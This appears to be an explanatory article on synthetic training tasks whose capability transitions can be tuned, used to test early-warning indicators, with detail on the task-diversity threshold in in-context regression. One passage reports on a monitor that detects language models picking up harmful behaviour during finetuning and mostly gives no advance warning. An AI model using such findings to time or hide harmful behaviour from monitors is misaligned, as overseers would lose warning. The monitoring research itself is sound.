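# Synthetic tasks with a tunable capability transition, and their use in testing warning indicators

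## Capability transitions, tunable parameters and warning indicators

A capability transition is a rapid change from failing a task to solving it as training time, the amount of data or a property of the task increases. These transitions occur in neural networks of very different sizes. A language model learns to copy repeated text during a short part of its training, and a very small network can perform at chance on a logic puzzle for most of a training run and then solve it. Developers want to know about a new ability before it appears, so researchers have proposed warning indicators, which are quantities measured before a transition that are meant to predict it. Candidates include oscillations in the training curve and the strength of internal components that a later capability needs.

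Warning indicators are hard to check. An indicator that rose before one capability appeared may have risen for another reason, and it may rise just as often when no capability follows. Testing it requires many cases in which it is known whether and when the capability appeared, and large training runs provide few of them. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint on small models, points out that frontier laboratories have one run of each model and no matching run in which the capability could not form.

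Published models provide less evidence about the timing of capability transitions than their number suggests. Howe examined five suites of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released saved copies from throughout training. All five began to copy repeated text at about 2.1 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Because the suites share their batch and context settings, they are nearly a single observation about timing. The saved copies are also far apart. In OLMo-2, another open model, the ability was absent at 1 billion tokens and present at 21 billion, so it could have appeared anywhere in between. Language-model capabilities also appear at different points in training depending on the network's random starting weights, according to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026).

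Small synthetic tasks are one way around the shortage. A short program, the task generator, produces all the training data. The experimenter can move the transition by changing a quantity in this program, called the tunable parameter. The networks are small enough that an experimenter can train hundreds of them. Howe's 118 language-model runs, for example, needed one consumer graphics card.

### Terms from machine learning

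A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss measures how wrong its outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and then moving all the weights a little that way. In symbols, with $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ updates, $L$ for the average loss on a batch of examples and $\eta$ for the learning rate,

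$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t).$$

The factor $(1-\lambda)$ shrinks the weights slightly at each update, which is called weight decay. Each update is one training step, and time in a training run is measured in steps.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes a sequence using attention, a mechanism that lets each position draw on earlier ones. The random seed is the number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in seed may behave differently.

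In-context learning means solving a task from a few examples supplied in the input, with no change to the weights. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy that comes long after accuracy on the training examples is high. The delay can vary widely with the learning rate. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that on SCAN, a language-learning benchmark, the jump came after roughly 1,700 steps at the highest learning rate tested and 115,000 at the lowest.

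### Transitions along training and transitions across runs

The transition point is the training time, or the value of the tunable parameter, at which the transition happens. Papers often do not distinguish between these two cases.

Some transitions happen during a single training run, when a network that could not do a task becomes able to do it. Sparse parity is the standard example. The network sees $n$ random bits, each plus or minus one, and must output the product of $k$ of them without being told which $k$. The product of any other set of bits has zero correlation with the right answer, so using a set with even one wrong bit gives no lower error than guessing at random. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that for most networks they trained on this task, loss and accuracy barely moved for a long time, and then error fell rapidly.

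Other transitions appear only across separate training runs. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to fit linear relationships from examples in the input. They varied task diversity, $M$, the number of distinct relationships in the training data. Networks with a small $M$ did well on the relationships they had trained on but poorly on new ones, while networks with a large enough $M$ also did well on new ones. Each network was trained with a fixed $M$, so no single network crosses the threshold.

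The meaning of "warning" depends on whether the transition occurs within a training run or across runs with different values of $M$. Within a run, an indicator can trigger some number of steps before the capability appears. Separate runs have no such order in time, so a warning would have to come from networks trained at smaller values of $M$, and its distance from the transition would be a difference in $M$.

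An experimenter can also mistake a transition during training for one across runs. Suppose the plateau in sparse parity lengthens as $k$ grows, and every network trains for the same number of steps. Final accuracy will then drop sharply at the value of $k$ where the plateau outlasts training, and longer training will move that drop to a higher $k$. The task-diversity threshold behaves differently. Raventós and colleagues found that below the threshold, more training data at the same $M$ pushed the network further towards recalling its old tasks. Extending training therefore helps to distinguish the two kinds of transition.

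Random seeds complicate both kinds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that runs with identical settings but different seeds can fall into two clusters of final performance, one of successes and one of failures. As models grow, the probability of success can change smoothly even when performance in any one series of runs appears to jump. A transition point estimated from one run per setting may therefore depend on the seeds used.

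Whether an ability appears suddenly can also depend on how it is measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the sequence of models, the task and the scoring function as parts of the definition of an ability, so a claim that omits one of them is incomplete. If an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, results on a test with a pass mark will still jump from zero to full success at some size. Such a jump is due more to the pass mark than to the network. Synthetic tasks make this problem easier to detect because the experimenter can record the continuous loss alongside the accuracy. However, the weights may still be changing steadily when both measures plateau.

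### Event time, lead time and false alarms

Scoring an indicator requires an exact time for the capability's arrival. This event time is the training step at which a run first meets a fixed success criterion. In the SCAN experiments, a run counted as having grokked once it reached a test accuracy of at least 0.98 and held it for three consecutive evaluations, so that a chance fluctuation would not count as an arrival.

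The criterion should also be absolute. Howe initially set it at half of each run's maximum score, but one late outlier in one Pythia suite was enough to make this rule fail. A run's maximum is also unknown until the run ends, so it is a poor reference point for a forecast.

Lead time is the event time minus the step at which the indicator raised its alarm:

$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

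A positive lead means that the alarm came first, which accuracy alone does not guarantee. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies the same definition to a monitor for language models that pick up harmful behaviour during further training, with the danger line set at a 6 percent rate of such behaviour. The monitor detects the change well enough, but usually not in advance. In the 24 held-out runs where both the observed rate and the monitor's estimate crossed the line, the median lead was zero steps. Four alarms came early, sixteen coincided with the crossing and four came late.

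A negative run is a training run in which the capability does not or cannot appear. Any alarm on such a run is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs that trigger one. Counting by individual measurements gives a different result. The misalignment monitor produced five readings above the threshold while the observed rate was still below it. These were errors as individual measurements but correct as warnings, because all five came from runs in which the observed rate later crossed the threshold.

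Howe separates negative runs into three kinds: runs that stopped too soon, runs in which the network settled on the wrong internal structure, and runs built so that the capability could not form. An alarm on a run that stopped too soon may have been right, since the capability might have formed with more training, so it would be unfair to count it as a false alarm.

The number of negative runs matters as much as their type. Howe requires at least five in every part of the data used for fitting or testing, and a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. Five runs are too few to confirm that rate. An indicator that gives no false alarms on five independent negative runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Bringing the upper limit below 5 percent takes 59 such runs without a false alarm, which is impractical with frontier models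 but feasible with small networks.

### Three strengths of "known"

A test on a known transition is only as good as the knowledge, and that knowledge comes in different strengths.

A theorem may give the transition point. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives, for a simplified attention model, the amount of training data at which the model begins to copy earlier tokens. This result does not depend on earlier training runs, so an experimenter cannot have fitted it to the data later used to test the indicator. However, the derivation assumes that tokens are drawn independently and with equal probability, which is not true of natural text. Other theorems give only the rate at which a quantity grows. For example, a bound stating that sparse parity takes on the order of $n^{O(k)}$ steps leaves the constants unspecified, so it cannot be used to calculate when the transition will occur.

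More often, experimenters locate the transition beforehand with a sweep, training networks at many settings of the tunable parameter and recording where, or when, the capability appears. Raventós and colleagues placed their threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ training tasks, the finest resolution possible when each setting doubles the last. A sweep measures actual networks, so it includes effects that the theory leaves out, but its result is established only for the architecture and training settings used. It can also yield a range of times. When Howe trained 30 transformers that differed only in seed, their event times ran from 5,650 to 7,400 steps. An experimenter can use such a sweep to estimate when the next run's transition will occur, but must find the exact step from the run itself.

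Experimenters can be most certain about whether a transition will occur when they have made it impossible by design. Howe did this in two ways for induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Some networks trained on a language without repetition, where induction brings no benefit. Others had a single layer, which is too shallow for the mechanism. Neither group acquired the ability. Blocked runs like these can expose an indicator's false alarms, but they cannot measure its lead time because no transition occurs. A proper test needs both blocked runs and runs in which the capability appears.

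### Induced collapses in ecology

Ecologists had the same shortage of known cases, so they caused collapses themselves. Their warning signals are based on the idea that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that this slowing tends to raise the variance and autocorrelation of the system's measurements, though some collapses happen without it.

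*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers added largemouth bass to a lake over three years until the predators reorganised its food web. They left a neighbouring lake alone as a reference. Warning signals appeared in the manipulated lake more than a year before the shift was complete. The signals were unlikely to be a false warning, because both lakes had the same weather and the researchers had caused the change deliberately. However, they manipulated only one lake, under conditions they called ideal.

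Experiments on laboratory populations can be replicated. Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, drove water flea populations to extinction through a controlled decline in their environment and saw warning signals as early as 110 days beforehand. Populations in constant environments, the equivalent of negative runs, did not show these signals. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, first found experimentally where yeast populations collapse, much as a sweep locates a transition in a network. This let them compare fluctuations near the tipping point with those further away.

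In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high-throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) exposed single-celled *Paramecium* to a pollutant or a predator and defined collapse as a fall below 10 percent of a reference abundance. They excluded the two populations that survived the predator. That was reasonable for a study of what precedes collapse, but counting false alarms requires populations that come under stress and survive.

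Synthetic tasks are the neural-network equivalent of these lakes and microcosms. Ecologists usually change the driver slowly while watching a single system, whereas a task generator's setting normally stays fixed for a whole run and only the weights change. With sparse parity, researchers can still watch a transition as it approaches. The task-diversity threshold is closer to the yeast experiment, which used separate populations at different distances from the tipping point.

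Three families of task have a tunable parameter of this sort: regression, parity and multi-step tasks. In a multi-step task, the network must combine several elementary operations to answer an item.

| Family | What the experimenter tunes | What jumps | Along which axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context linear regression | Number of distinct training tasks, $M$ | Ability to solve tasks absent from the training data | Across separately trained runs |
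| Sparse parity | Number of relevant bits, $k$, and input length, $n$ | Accuracy, from chance to near-perfect | Training time inside one run |
| Multi-step tasks | Number of elementary steps combined (compositional depth) | Accuracy on items that need all the steps | Training time inside one run |

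## In-context linear regression: the number of training tasks decides what is learned

In linear regression, an output depends on several inputs, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient, and the solver has to work out the coefficients from examples. The price of a flat might be so much per square metre plus so much per room. In the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, each task is a list of coefficients, which a transformer must infer from example pairs in its input. There are exact formulas for the best possible predictions when only the training tasks can occur and when any task can. The experimenters could therefore check which formula better matched a trained network's predictions.

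### How the task generator works

The generator produces the training data in four steps.

1. Before training starts, it draws $M$ vectors $\mathbf{w}^{(1)},\dots,\mathbf{w}^{(M)}$ from a standard normal distribution in $D$ dimensions. These are the training tasks, and they stay fixed for the whole run.
2. For each training sequence, it picks one of the $M$ vectors at random, with equal probability.
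3. It draws $K$ new inputs $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_K$ and computes $y_k=\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_k+\varepsilon_k$ for each, where $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$.
4. It arranges the results as $\mathbf{x}_1,y_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_K,y_K$. At every position the network predicts $y_k$ from the input $\mathbf{x}_k$ and the pairs that came before it.

The training loss is the squared error averaged over the $K$ predictions, the first made with no examples and the last with $K-1$. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ never appears in the sequence. The inputs and noise are new each time, so only the $M$ vectors recur and the network has no repeated sequences to memorize.

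The standard setting is $D=8$, $K=16$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$. The main network, called the base model, is a GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers and 128-dimensional embeddings, meaning that it carries 128 values at each position. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in total. A larger $M$ divides this total among more tasks, so each task gets 2 million sequences when $M=64$ and about 7,800 when $M=2^{14}$.

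To test the model on old tasks, the generator reuses the $M$ training vectors with new inputs and noise. To test it on new tasks, the generator draws a fresh vector from the normal distribution for every sequence.

### The memorizing and generalizing predictors

Under squared error, the best estimate of an unknown vector is the average of all candidate vectors, weighted by their probability given the examples. The two predictors average over different sets of candidates.

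The memorizing predictor admits only the $M$ training vectors. Its name, dMMSE, stands for discrete minimum mean squared error. Before the $k$th output, it works out how badly each training vector fits the examples so far:

$$E_i=\sum_{j<k}\left(\mathbf{x}_j^\top\mathbf{w}^{(i)}-y_j\right)^2.$$

Its estimate is an average of the training vectors in which a poor fit gives a vector an exponentially small share:

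$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k^{\text{dMMSE}}=\frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/(2\sigma^2)}\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/(2\sigma^2)}}.$$

The generalizing predictor admits every vector, with the normal distribution as the starting probability. The average then reduces to ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k^{\text{ridge}}=\left(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}.$$

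Here the rows of $\mathbf{X}$ are the earlier inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ lists their outputs and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The term $\sigma^2\mathbf{I}$ shrinks the estimate towards zero, more so when the data are noisier. The formula does not depend on the training tasks. Each predictor then multiplies its estimate by the new input to get $\hat y_k=\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k^\top\mathbf{x}_k$.

The training data contain only the $M$ tasks, so no predictor can achieve a lower training loss than dMMSE, and the training objective does not measure performance on new tasks. A network that behaves like ridge therefore has a higher training loss than dMMSE, but the gap shrinks as $M$ grows. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for any given set of examples, the dMMSE estimate approaches the ridge estimate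 as $M$ goes to infinity. At every finite $M$, however, a network that behaves like ridge can still lower its loss by specialising to the training tasks.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose $D=1$, the only training tasks are $w=+1$ and $w=-1$, and the noise variance is 0.25. The network has received one pair, $x=1$ and $y=0.5$.

The task $w=+1$ predicts an output of 1 and misses by 0.5, so its share before normalising is $\exp(-0.25/0.5)\approx0.607$. The task $w=-1$ misses by 1.5, which gives $\exp(-2.25/0.5)\approx0.011$. The two estimates are

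$$\hat w^{\text{dMMSE}}=\frac{0.607\cdot(+1)+0.011\cdot(-1)}{0.607+0.011}\approx0.96,\qquad \hat w^{\text{ridge}}=\frac{1\cdot0.5}{1^2+0.25}=0.40.$$

If the sequence came from a new task with $w=0.5$, ridge is better, with an error of 0.10 compared with 0.46 for dMMSE. If it came from the old task $w=+1$, dMMSE is better, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.60 for ridge.

The observation in this example happens to contain no noise if $w=0.5$, which flatters ridge a little. Averaging over all the values that the noise could have taken gives a fairer comparison, shown here as the mean squared error of the estimate after one observation at $x=1$:

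| True task | dMMSE | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Old task, $w=+1$ or $w=-1$ | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| New task, $w=0.5$ | 0.37 | 0.17 |

More examples do not make dMMSE accurate on the new task. After 16 observations at $x=1$ whose outputs average 0.5, ridge estimates 0.49, close to the true value, while dMMSE estimates 1.00. dMMSE puts nearly all the weight on the training task that fits least badly, and more evidence cannot move its estimate outside the range of the training tasks.

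### Measuring which predictor a network resembles

A network's error alone does not reveal how it arrives at its predictions. Raventós and colleagues therefore compared predictions directly. With $f_\theta(S_k)$ for the network's prediction from the sequence up to $\mathbf{x}_k$, and $\hat y_k$ for the prediction of either dMMSE or ridge, the distance is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{D}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat y_k-f_\theta(S_k)\right)^2\right].$$

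The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over tasks, inputs and noise. A distance of zero means that the network and the formula give the same answer at every position. Two predictors and two kinds of test task give four distances per network. Of these, the distance to ridge on new tasks locates the threshold.

This measure has a weakness at large $M$, where dMMSE and ridge become similar, so a network close to one is also close to the other. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) account for this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* by comparing the network's distance from each predictor with the distance between the predictors. Their score is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. They found the same shift with task diversity in regression, classification and a task about guessing the contents of urns, so it is not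 specific to linear regression.

### Performance changes gradually with M

Up to about $M=2^6$, or 64 tasks, the base model's error on old tasks was close to that of dMMSE, the lowest possible. On new tasks, its error was far higher than ridge's. Above 64 tasks, the model's error moved away from dMMSE's and towards ridge's on both old and new tasks. It began to clearly outperform dMMSE on new tasks, but its error on old ones was higher than dMMSE's.

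A further test used tasks between two training vectors, made by blending the pair in varying proportions and rescaling each blend to the pair's average length. Without rescaling, a plain average of two unrelated vectors would be too short to be a typical task. With $2^5$ training tasks, the network matched dMMSE at every proportion and did badly in the middle, where the task is furthest from the training tasks. With $2^{10}$, it beat dMMSE in the middle but fell short of ridge. With $2^{15}$, it did as well as ridge there too.

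These curves are smooth and show no single value of $M$ at which the ability appears. The network starts to beat dMMSE on new tasks somewhere above $M = 64$, but it matches ridge only when $M$ is in the tens of thousands. Using this task as a known case for testing a warning indicator requires a better definition of the transition point than either of these criteria.

### Locating the threshold where the curves cross

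Raventós and colleagues based their definition on the effect of extra data. At each $M$ they trained networks for 500,000 steps with 256, 512 or 1,024 sequences per step, which doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task without adding tasks. One would expect more data to bring a network closer to dMMSE at every $M$, since dMMSE has the lowest training loss.

More data moved the networks away from ridge only up to a certain number of tasks. Networks with more data ended up further from ridge at $M=2^{12}$ but closer to it at $M=2^{16}$, even though getting closer meant moving away from the lowest training loss. When the distance to ridge is plotted against $M$, with one curve for each amount of data, the curves cross at the task-diversity threshold $M^*$. For the base model, $M^*$ lies between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, well above the 64 at which the network's performance first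 departs from dMMSE.

The crossing also explains how a smooth curve can be evidence of a sharp transition. Extra data raise the curve to the left of $M^*$ and lower it to the right, so the curve becomes steeper around $M^*$ each time the data double, while the crossing stays in place. If this continued without end, every network below $M^*$ would finish at dMMSE and every network above it at ridge, and the curve would become a step. Physicists use a similar method to locate phase transitions in simulations. A finite system shows only a blurred version of the transition, so they plot a statistic against temperature for several system sizes and look for the temperature at which the curves meet. Here, the number of training sequences corresponds to system size.

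The step is an extrapolation, however. The amount of data used to train the base model varied by a factor of four, and no experiment reaches the limit of unlimited data. A later paper, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026), disputes that the threshold would survive in that limit. It treats ridge-like behaviour as a stage on the way to memorizing. The experiment does establish a reversal in the effect of extra data over the range tested.

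The crossing point seems to depend on the number of sequences per task rather than on batch size itself, at least within the range tested. Doubling the number of steps to one million at the original batch size gave a crossing at the same $M$. The experimenters also varied batch size while keeping the total number of sequences constant: 128 sequences per batch for one million steps, 256 for 500,000 and 512 for 250,000. These networks behaved identically at every $M$.

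For their other experiments, they found $M^*$ from two batch sizes, 256 and 512. This takes fewer training runs, but any two curves cross if their order reverses, so a third is needed to check whether the crossing point stays the same across batch sizes.

### The turning point within a run, and its disappearance

Networks above the threshold might not have trained for long enough. If so, they would learn ridge regression before dMMSE as the other networks do, but more slowly, and the threshold would be an effect of stopping early.

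To test this, Raventós and colleagues used a smaller network with 4 layers and 64-dimensional embeddings. Its threshold is lower, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. In runs below the threshold, the distance to ridge typically fell early in training, reached a minimum at step $t^*$, and then rose as the network moved towards dMMSE. They call $t^*$ the early stopping time because ridge works on new tasks, so stopping there would give the best performance on them.

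Up to $M=2^{10}$, the early stopping time followed a simple law:

$$t^*\propto M^{0.47}.$$

$t^*$ grows slightly more slowly than the square root of the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks multiplies $t^*$ by about 1.4. The law gives this family an event within a single run whose timing depends on $M$ in a known way, which the comparison across separate runs lacks. However, the event is the start of a loss of ability, so an indicator that anticipated it would be warning of a decline rather than a new capability.

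Above $2^{10}$ tasks, the law no longer held. When the experimenters extended training to 2 million steps of 512 sequences each, eight times the data of the standard run, the distance to ridge kept falling to the end. Under the law, it would have taken only 1.4 times as long to reach its minimum at $2^{11}$ tasks as at $2^{10}$. The longer training did not move the crossing either. Networks above the threshold had learning curves much like that of a network trained on an endless supply of new tasks, and they reached similar final accuracy.

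This is good evidence against a simple shortage of training, but it is not conclusive. As Raventós and colleagues mention, the learning rate in these runs declined to zero by the last step, so later training could change the network less and less. The break in the law also comes at a slightly smaller $M$ than the crossing, so the two methods give different estimates of where the behaviour changes.

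Comparing the trained weights gives another value for the transition. The experimenters averaged the weights of two small networks, one trained on $M$ tasks and the other on an unlimited supply, and measured how much higher the training loss was for the average than for the two original networks. A small rise, or barrier, suggests that gradient descent has brought both networks to the same region of solutions. The barrier was large below about $2^{13}$ tasks and small above. For the same architecture, the early stopping law fails above $2^{10}$ tasks, the curves cross near $2^{11.5}$ and the barrier disappears near $2^{13}$. A study that uses this transition as a known case should state which threshold it uses, because they differ by up to a factor of eight.

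### Blurred memory is not enough to explain the result

Another explanation is that the network does memorize its tasks, but with thousands of vectors to store, it might store each one imprecisely. The imprecise copies would cover some of the space between the original vectors and so happen to help on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues built a predictor that works this way, called smoothed dMMSE. It replaces each training vector with a Gaussian distribution centred on it and applies the same averaging rule. With zero width this is ordinary dMMSE, while very wide Gaussians put most of the probability on vectors far larger than any that occur. In the one-dimensional example, Gaussians with variance 0.25 around $+1$ and $-1$ lower the estimate from 0.96 to 0.63, closer to ridge's 0.40 and to the new task at 0.5.

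The experimenters chose the cloud width that gave the smoothed predictor the lowest error on new tasks, an advantage over the transformer, which saw only old tasks in training. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the transformer still beat the smoothed predictor, so this kind of imprecise storage cannot account for its performance. The test covers only round clouds of equal width, and a network could store tasks imprecisely in other ways.

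### What else moves the threshold

The threshold number of training tasks doubled whenever the task dimension doubled, from roughly $2^{14}$ at $D=8$ to $2^{15}$ at $D=16$ and $2^{16}$ at $D=32$. The experimenters measured this with a larger network, with 12 layers and 256-dimensional embeddings, which has enough capacity to match ridge regression at $D=32$. They set the number of examples to $K=2D$ and raised the noise as $D$ grew to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant.

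That growth is slow compared with the volume of the space of possible tasks, which increases exponentially with $D$. A predictor that needed a training task near every new one would therefore need exponentially more training tasks as $D$ increased. At $M=2^{20}$, the largest value tested, dMMSE moved further from ridge as $D$ increased, while the transformer's distance to ridge hardly changed. The linear rule is based on three points, each located only to within about a factor of two, so it is a rough guide to where to start a sweep at another dimension.

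Weight decay lowers the threshold. When the experimenters raised weight decay over three orders of magnitude in the base model, the crossing moved consistently to smaller $M$. More weight decay could therefore bring the transition within reach of a smaller set of tasks, but it also left the networks above the threshold further from ridge, so their ability was less complete.

Larger networks can need more training tasks before the transition occurs. In the small model, wider embeddings and more layers each raised the threshold. In the base model, wider embeddings made no visible difference, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that this model is already large enough that its threshold no longer depends on capacity. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar levelling-off in a related task, where the transition moved from about $2^{5}$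 tasks at a width of 32 to $2^{8.3}$ at 256, and then only to $2^{8.6}$ at 512.

At $M=2^{13}$, more data moves the small model towards ridge and the base model away from it. Enlarging the network while keeping the task generator fixed can therefore move it from the generalizing side of the threshold to the memorizing side, contrary to the usual expectation that abilities appear as models grow.

The shape of the task distribution seems to matter less. When the experimenters drew the coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which produces more values near zero and more extreme values than the normal distribution, the base model's threshold was again between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$. Ridge regression is not the best predictor for these tasks, so they compared the model with a network trained on an unlimited supply of them.

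A threshold measured on one network also cannot be used for another. Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same dimension and number of examples but half the noise variance and a two-layer transformer. Their networks resembled dMMSE up to 128 tasks and ridge from 362 upwards, and those at 182 and 256 fell in between. Part of the gap from $2^{14}$ may come from the method, because they judged by which predictor the finished network resembled and did not look for a crossing. Turnbull and Simon ran a similar sweep at $D=8$ and noise variance 0.25 on a model without attention, which approached ridge by about 64 tasks.

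Raventós and colleagues have released the code for *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning*, and they say one training run takes about four hours on an eight-core TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. At that rate, a new sweep over twenty values of $M$ at two batch sizes would take around 160 hours.

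## Why the task-diversity threshold lies where it does, and whether it stays there

A sweep locates the task-diversity threshold for one network and one training recipe. A theory could predict the threshold for other networks and recipes, and whether a network above it would stay above it if training continued far beyond any practical length. Theorists have solved a simplified version of the regression task. Two other groups explain the behaviour of full transformers as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, which raises doubts about whether the threshold is a fixed number of tasks.

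### A simplified transformer with an exact solution

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) analysed the task in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. Linear attention is a stripped-down attention layer without the normalisation step and fully connected layers of a transformer. Apart from one minor term, its prediction for a new input $\mathbf{x}$ after $\ell$ example pairs is

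$$\hat y=\mathbf{x}^\top\,\Gamma\left(\frac{D}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}y_i\mathbf{x}_i\right).$$

The sum in brackets is a rough estimate of the task vector, and the matrix $\Gamma$ holds the trained weights that correct it. Finding the best $\Gamma$ is itself a ridge regression with an exact solution, so the theory involves no gradient descent and no training steps.

The analysis lets the dimension $D$ go to infinity while three ratios stay fixed:

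$$\frac{\ell}{D},\qquad \kappa=\frac{M}{D},\qquad \tau=\frac{n}{D^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of training sequences. Each ratio has a reason. Estimating $D$ coefficients takes a number of examples proportional to $D$. Learning how tasks vary in $D$ dimensions takes a number of tasks proportional to $D$. The matrix $\Gamma$ has about $D^2$ entries, so fitting it takes a number of sequences proportional to $D^2$.

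Lu and colleagues measure generalization by the error on new tasks minus the error on old ones. Ridge regression has a gap of zero because it does equally well on both. When contexts are long and training sequences plentiful, the gap for linear attention becomes

$$g=\begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\left(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa<1\\[2mm] 0 & \kappa>1,\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance and $c$ is the ratio of $\tau$ to $\ell/D$, held fixed in this limit. The transition therefore comes at $\kappa=1$, where there are as many training tasks as dimensions.

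Without noise, the formula reduces to $1-\kappa$. When the number of training tasks $M$ is smaller than the number of dimensions $D$, some directions are orthogonal to every training task, and the network learns nothing about them. On average, a new random task has a fraction $1-\kappa$ of its squared length in those directions, and the network misses that fraction. With half as many tasks as dimensions, the extra error is half the variance of the outputs.

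The gap shrinks to zero without a jump, but its slope changes abruptly at $\kappa=1$. Wurgaft and colleagues call this a second-order transition, the physics term for such a change. The slope changes abruptly only in the limit. With contexts of realistic length the curve is smooth, and far above the transition the gap falls in proportion to $1/\kappa$. The memorizing predictor closes the gap far more slowly. Parts of the derivation rest on plausible but unproven steps, which Lu and colleagues supported with simulations at dimensions of 100 to 140.

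They then trained full transformers, with standard attention and fully connected layers, at dimensions of 20, 40 and 80. When they plotted the gap against $M/D$, the curves for the three dimensions roughly coincided, and the gap approached zero slightly below $M/D=1$. This supports the proportional scaling and suggests that a full transformer needs somewhat fewer tasks than linear attention.

Raventós and colleagues also found a threshold proportional to dimension, but at eight dimensions theirs is above 16,000 tasks, while the solvable model's is eight tasks. One reason is that they used a stricter test. The solvable model's threshold is where a network's error is about the same on new tasks as on old ones, whereas theirs is where extra data stops pushing the network towards memorizing.

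Linear attention also cannot memorize the way dMMSE does, because dMMSE weights each stored task by an exponential of its fit, and no choice of $\Gamma$ can reproduce that. Linear attention fails below $\kappa=1$ because some directions are missing from the training tasks.

The full transformers could in principle have memorized individual tasks, but they had little data to do it with. Lu and colleagues trained them on a fixed set of $10D^2$ sequences, which at $M=D$ gives 200 sequences per task when $D=20$ and 800 when $D=80$. Raventós and colleagues used thousands per task even near their threshold. The solvable model thus explains why the threshold grows with dimension, but finding the threshold of a particular network still requires a sweep.

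As the training set grows, the model's error on new tasks rises to a peak where the number of sequences equals the number of weights, at $n=D^2$, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Full transformers showed the same peak, at a number of sequences that grew roughly as the square of the dimension. An experimenter who enlarges a fixed training set could therefore mistake the fall after the peak for the effect of more diverse tasks. Lu and colleagues do not expect the peak when every training sequence is new, as in the generator that Raventós and colleagues used.

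### Why a network generalizes first and memorizes later

The memorizing predictor always has the lower training loss, so it is not obvious why a network would learn ridge regression at all. The answer from Wurgaft and colleagues is that ridge is simpler. They describe training as a Bayesian choice between two hypotheses, the memorizing predictor and the generalizing one. The network's output is then a weighted average of the two predictions, and the weight $p$ on the memorizing predictor changes with training. By Bayes' rule,

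$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{mem})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{gen})}+\log\frac{P(\text{mem})}{P(\text{gen})}.$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the training data. Let $\Delta L(M)$ be the average loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorizing one. For an ideal learner, each sequence would add $\Delta L(M)$ to the log-odds. Networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically approaches its final value as a power law, with an excess proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ after $N$ steps. Adding up this excess over the whole run gives an effective amount of data:

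$$N_{\text{eff}}\propto\sum_{n=1}^{N}n^{-\alpha}\propto N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The second term is the preference for one predictor over the other before any data arrive. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that this preference falls exponentially with complexity, as $2^{-C^{\beta}}$, where $C$ is the size in bits of a predictor's program and stored data after compression. The memorizing predictor has to store all $M$ training tasks, so its size grows with $M$, while the generalizing predictor's stays the same. With $\Delta C(M)=\ln 2\,(C_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta})$ for the complexity gap, the log-odds become

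$$\eta(N,M)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\Delta C(M).$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast evidence accumulates. Early in training, $N$ is small, the complexity gap dominates, and the network behaves like ridge. As $N$ grows, the evidence outweighs the complexity gap and the network shifts towards memorizing. This explains temporary generalization, in which a network first does well on new tasks and later loses that ability.

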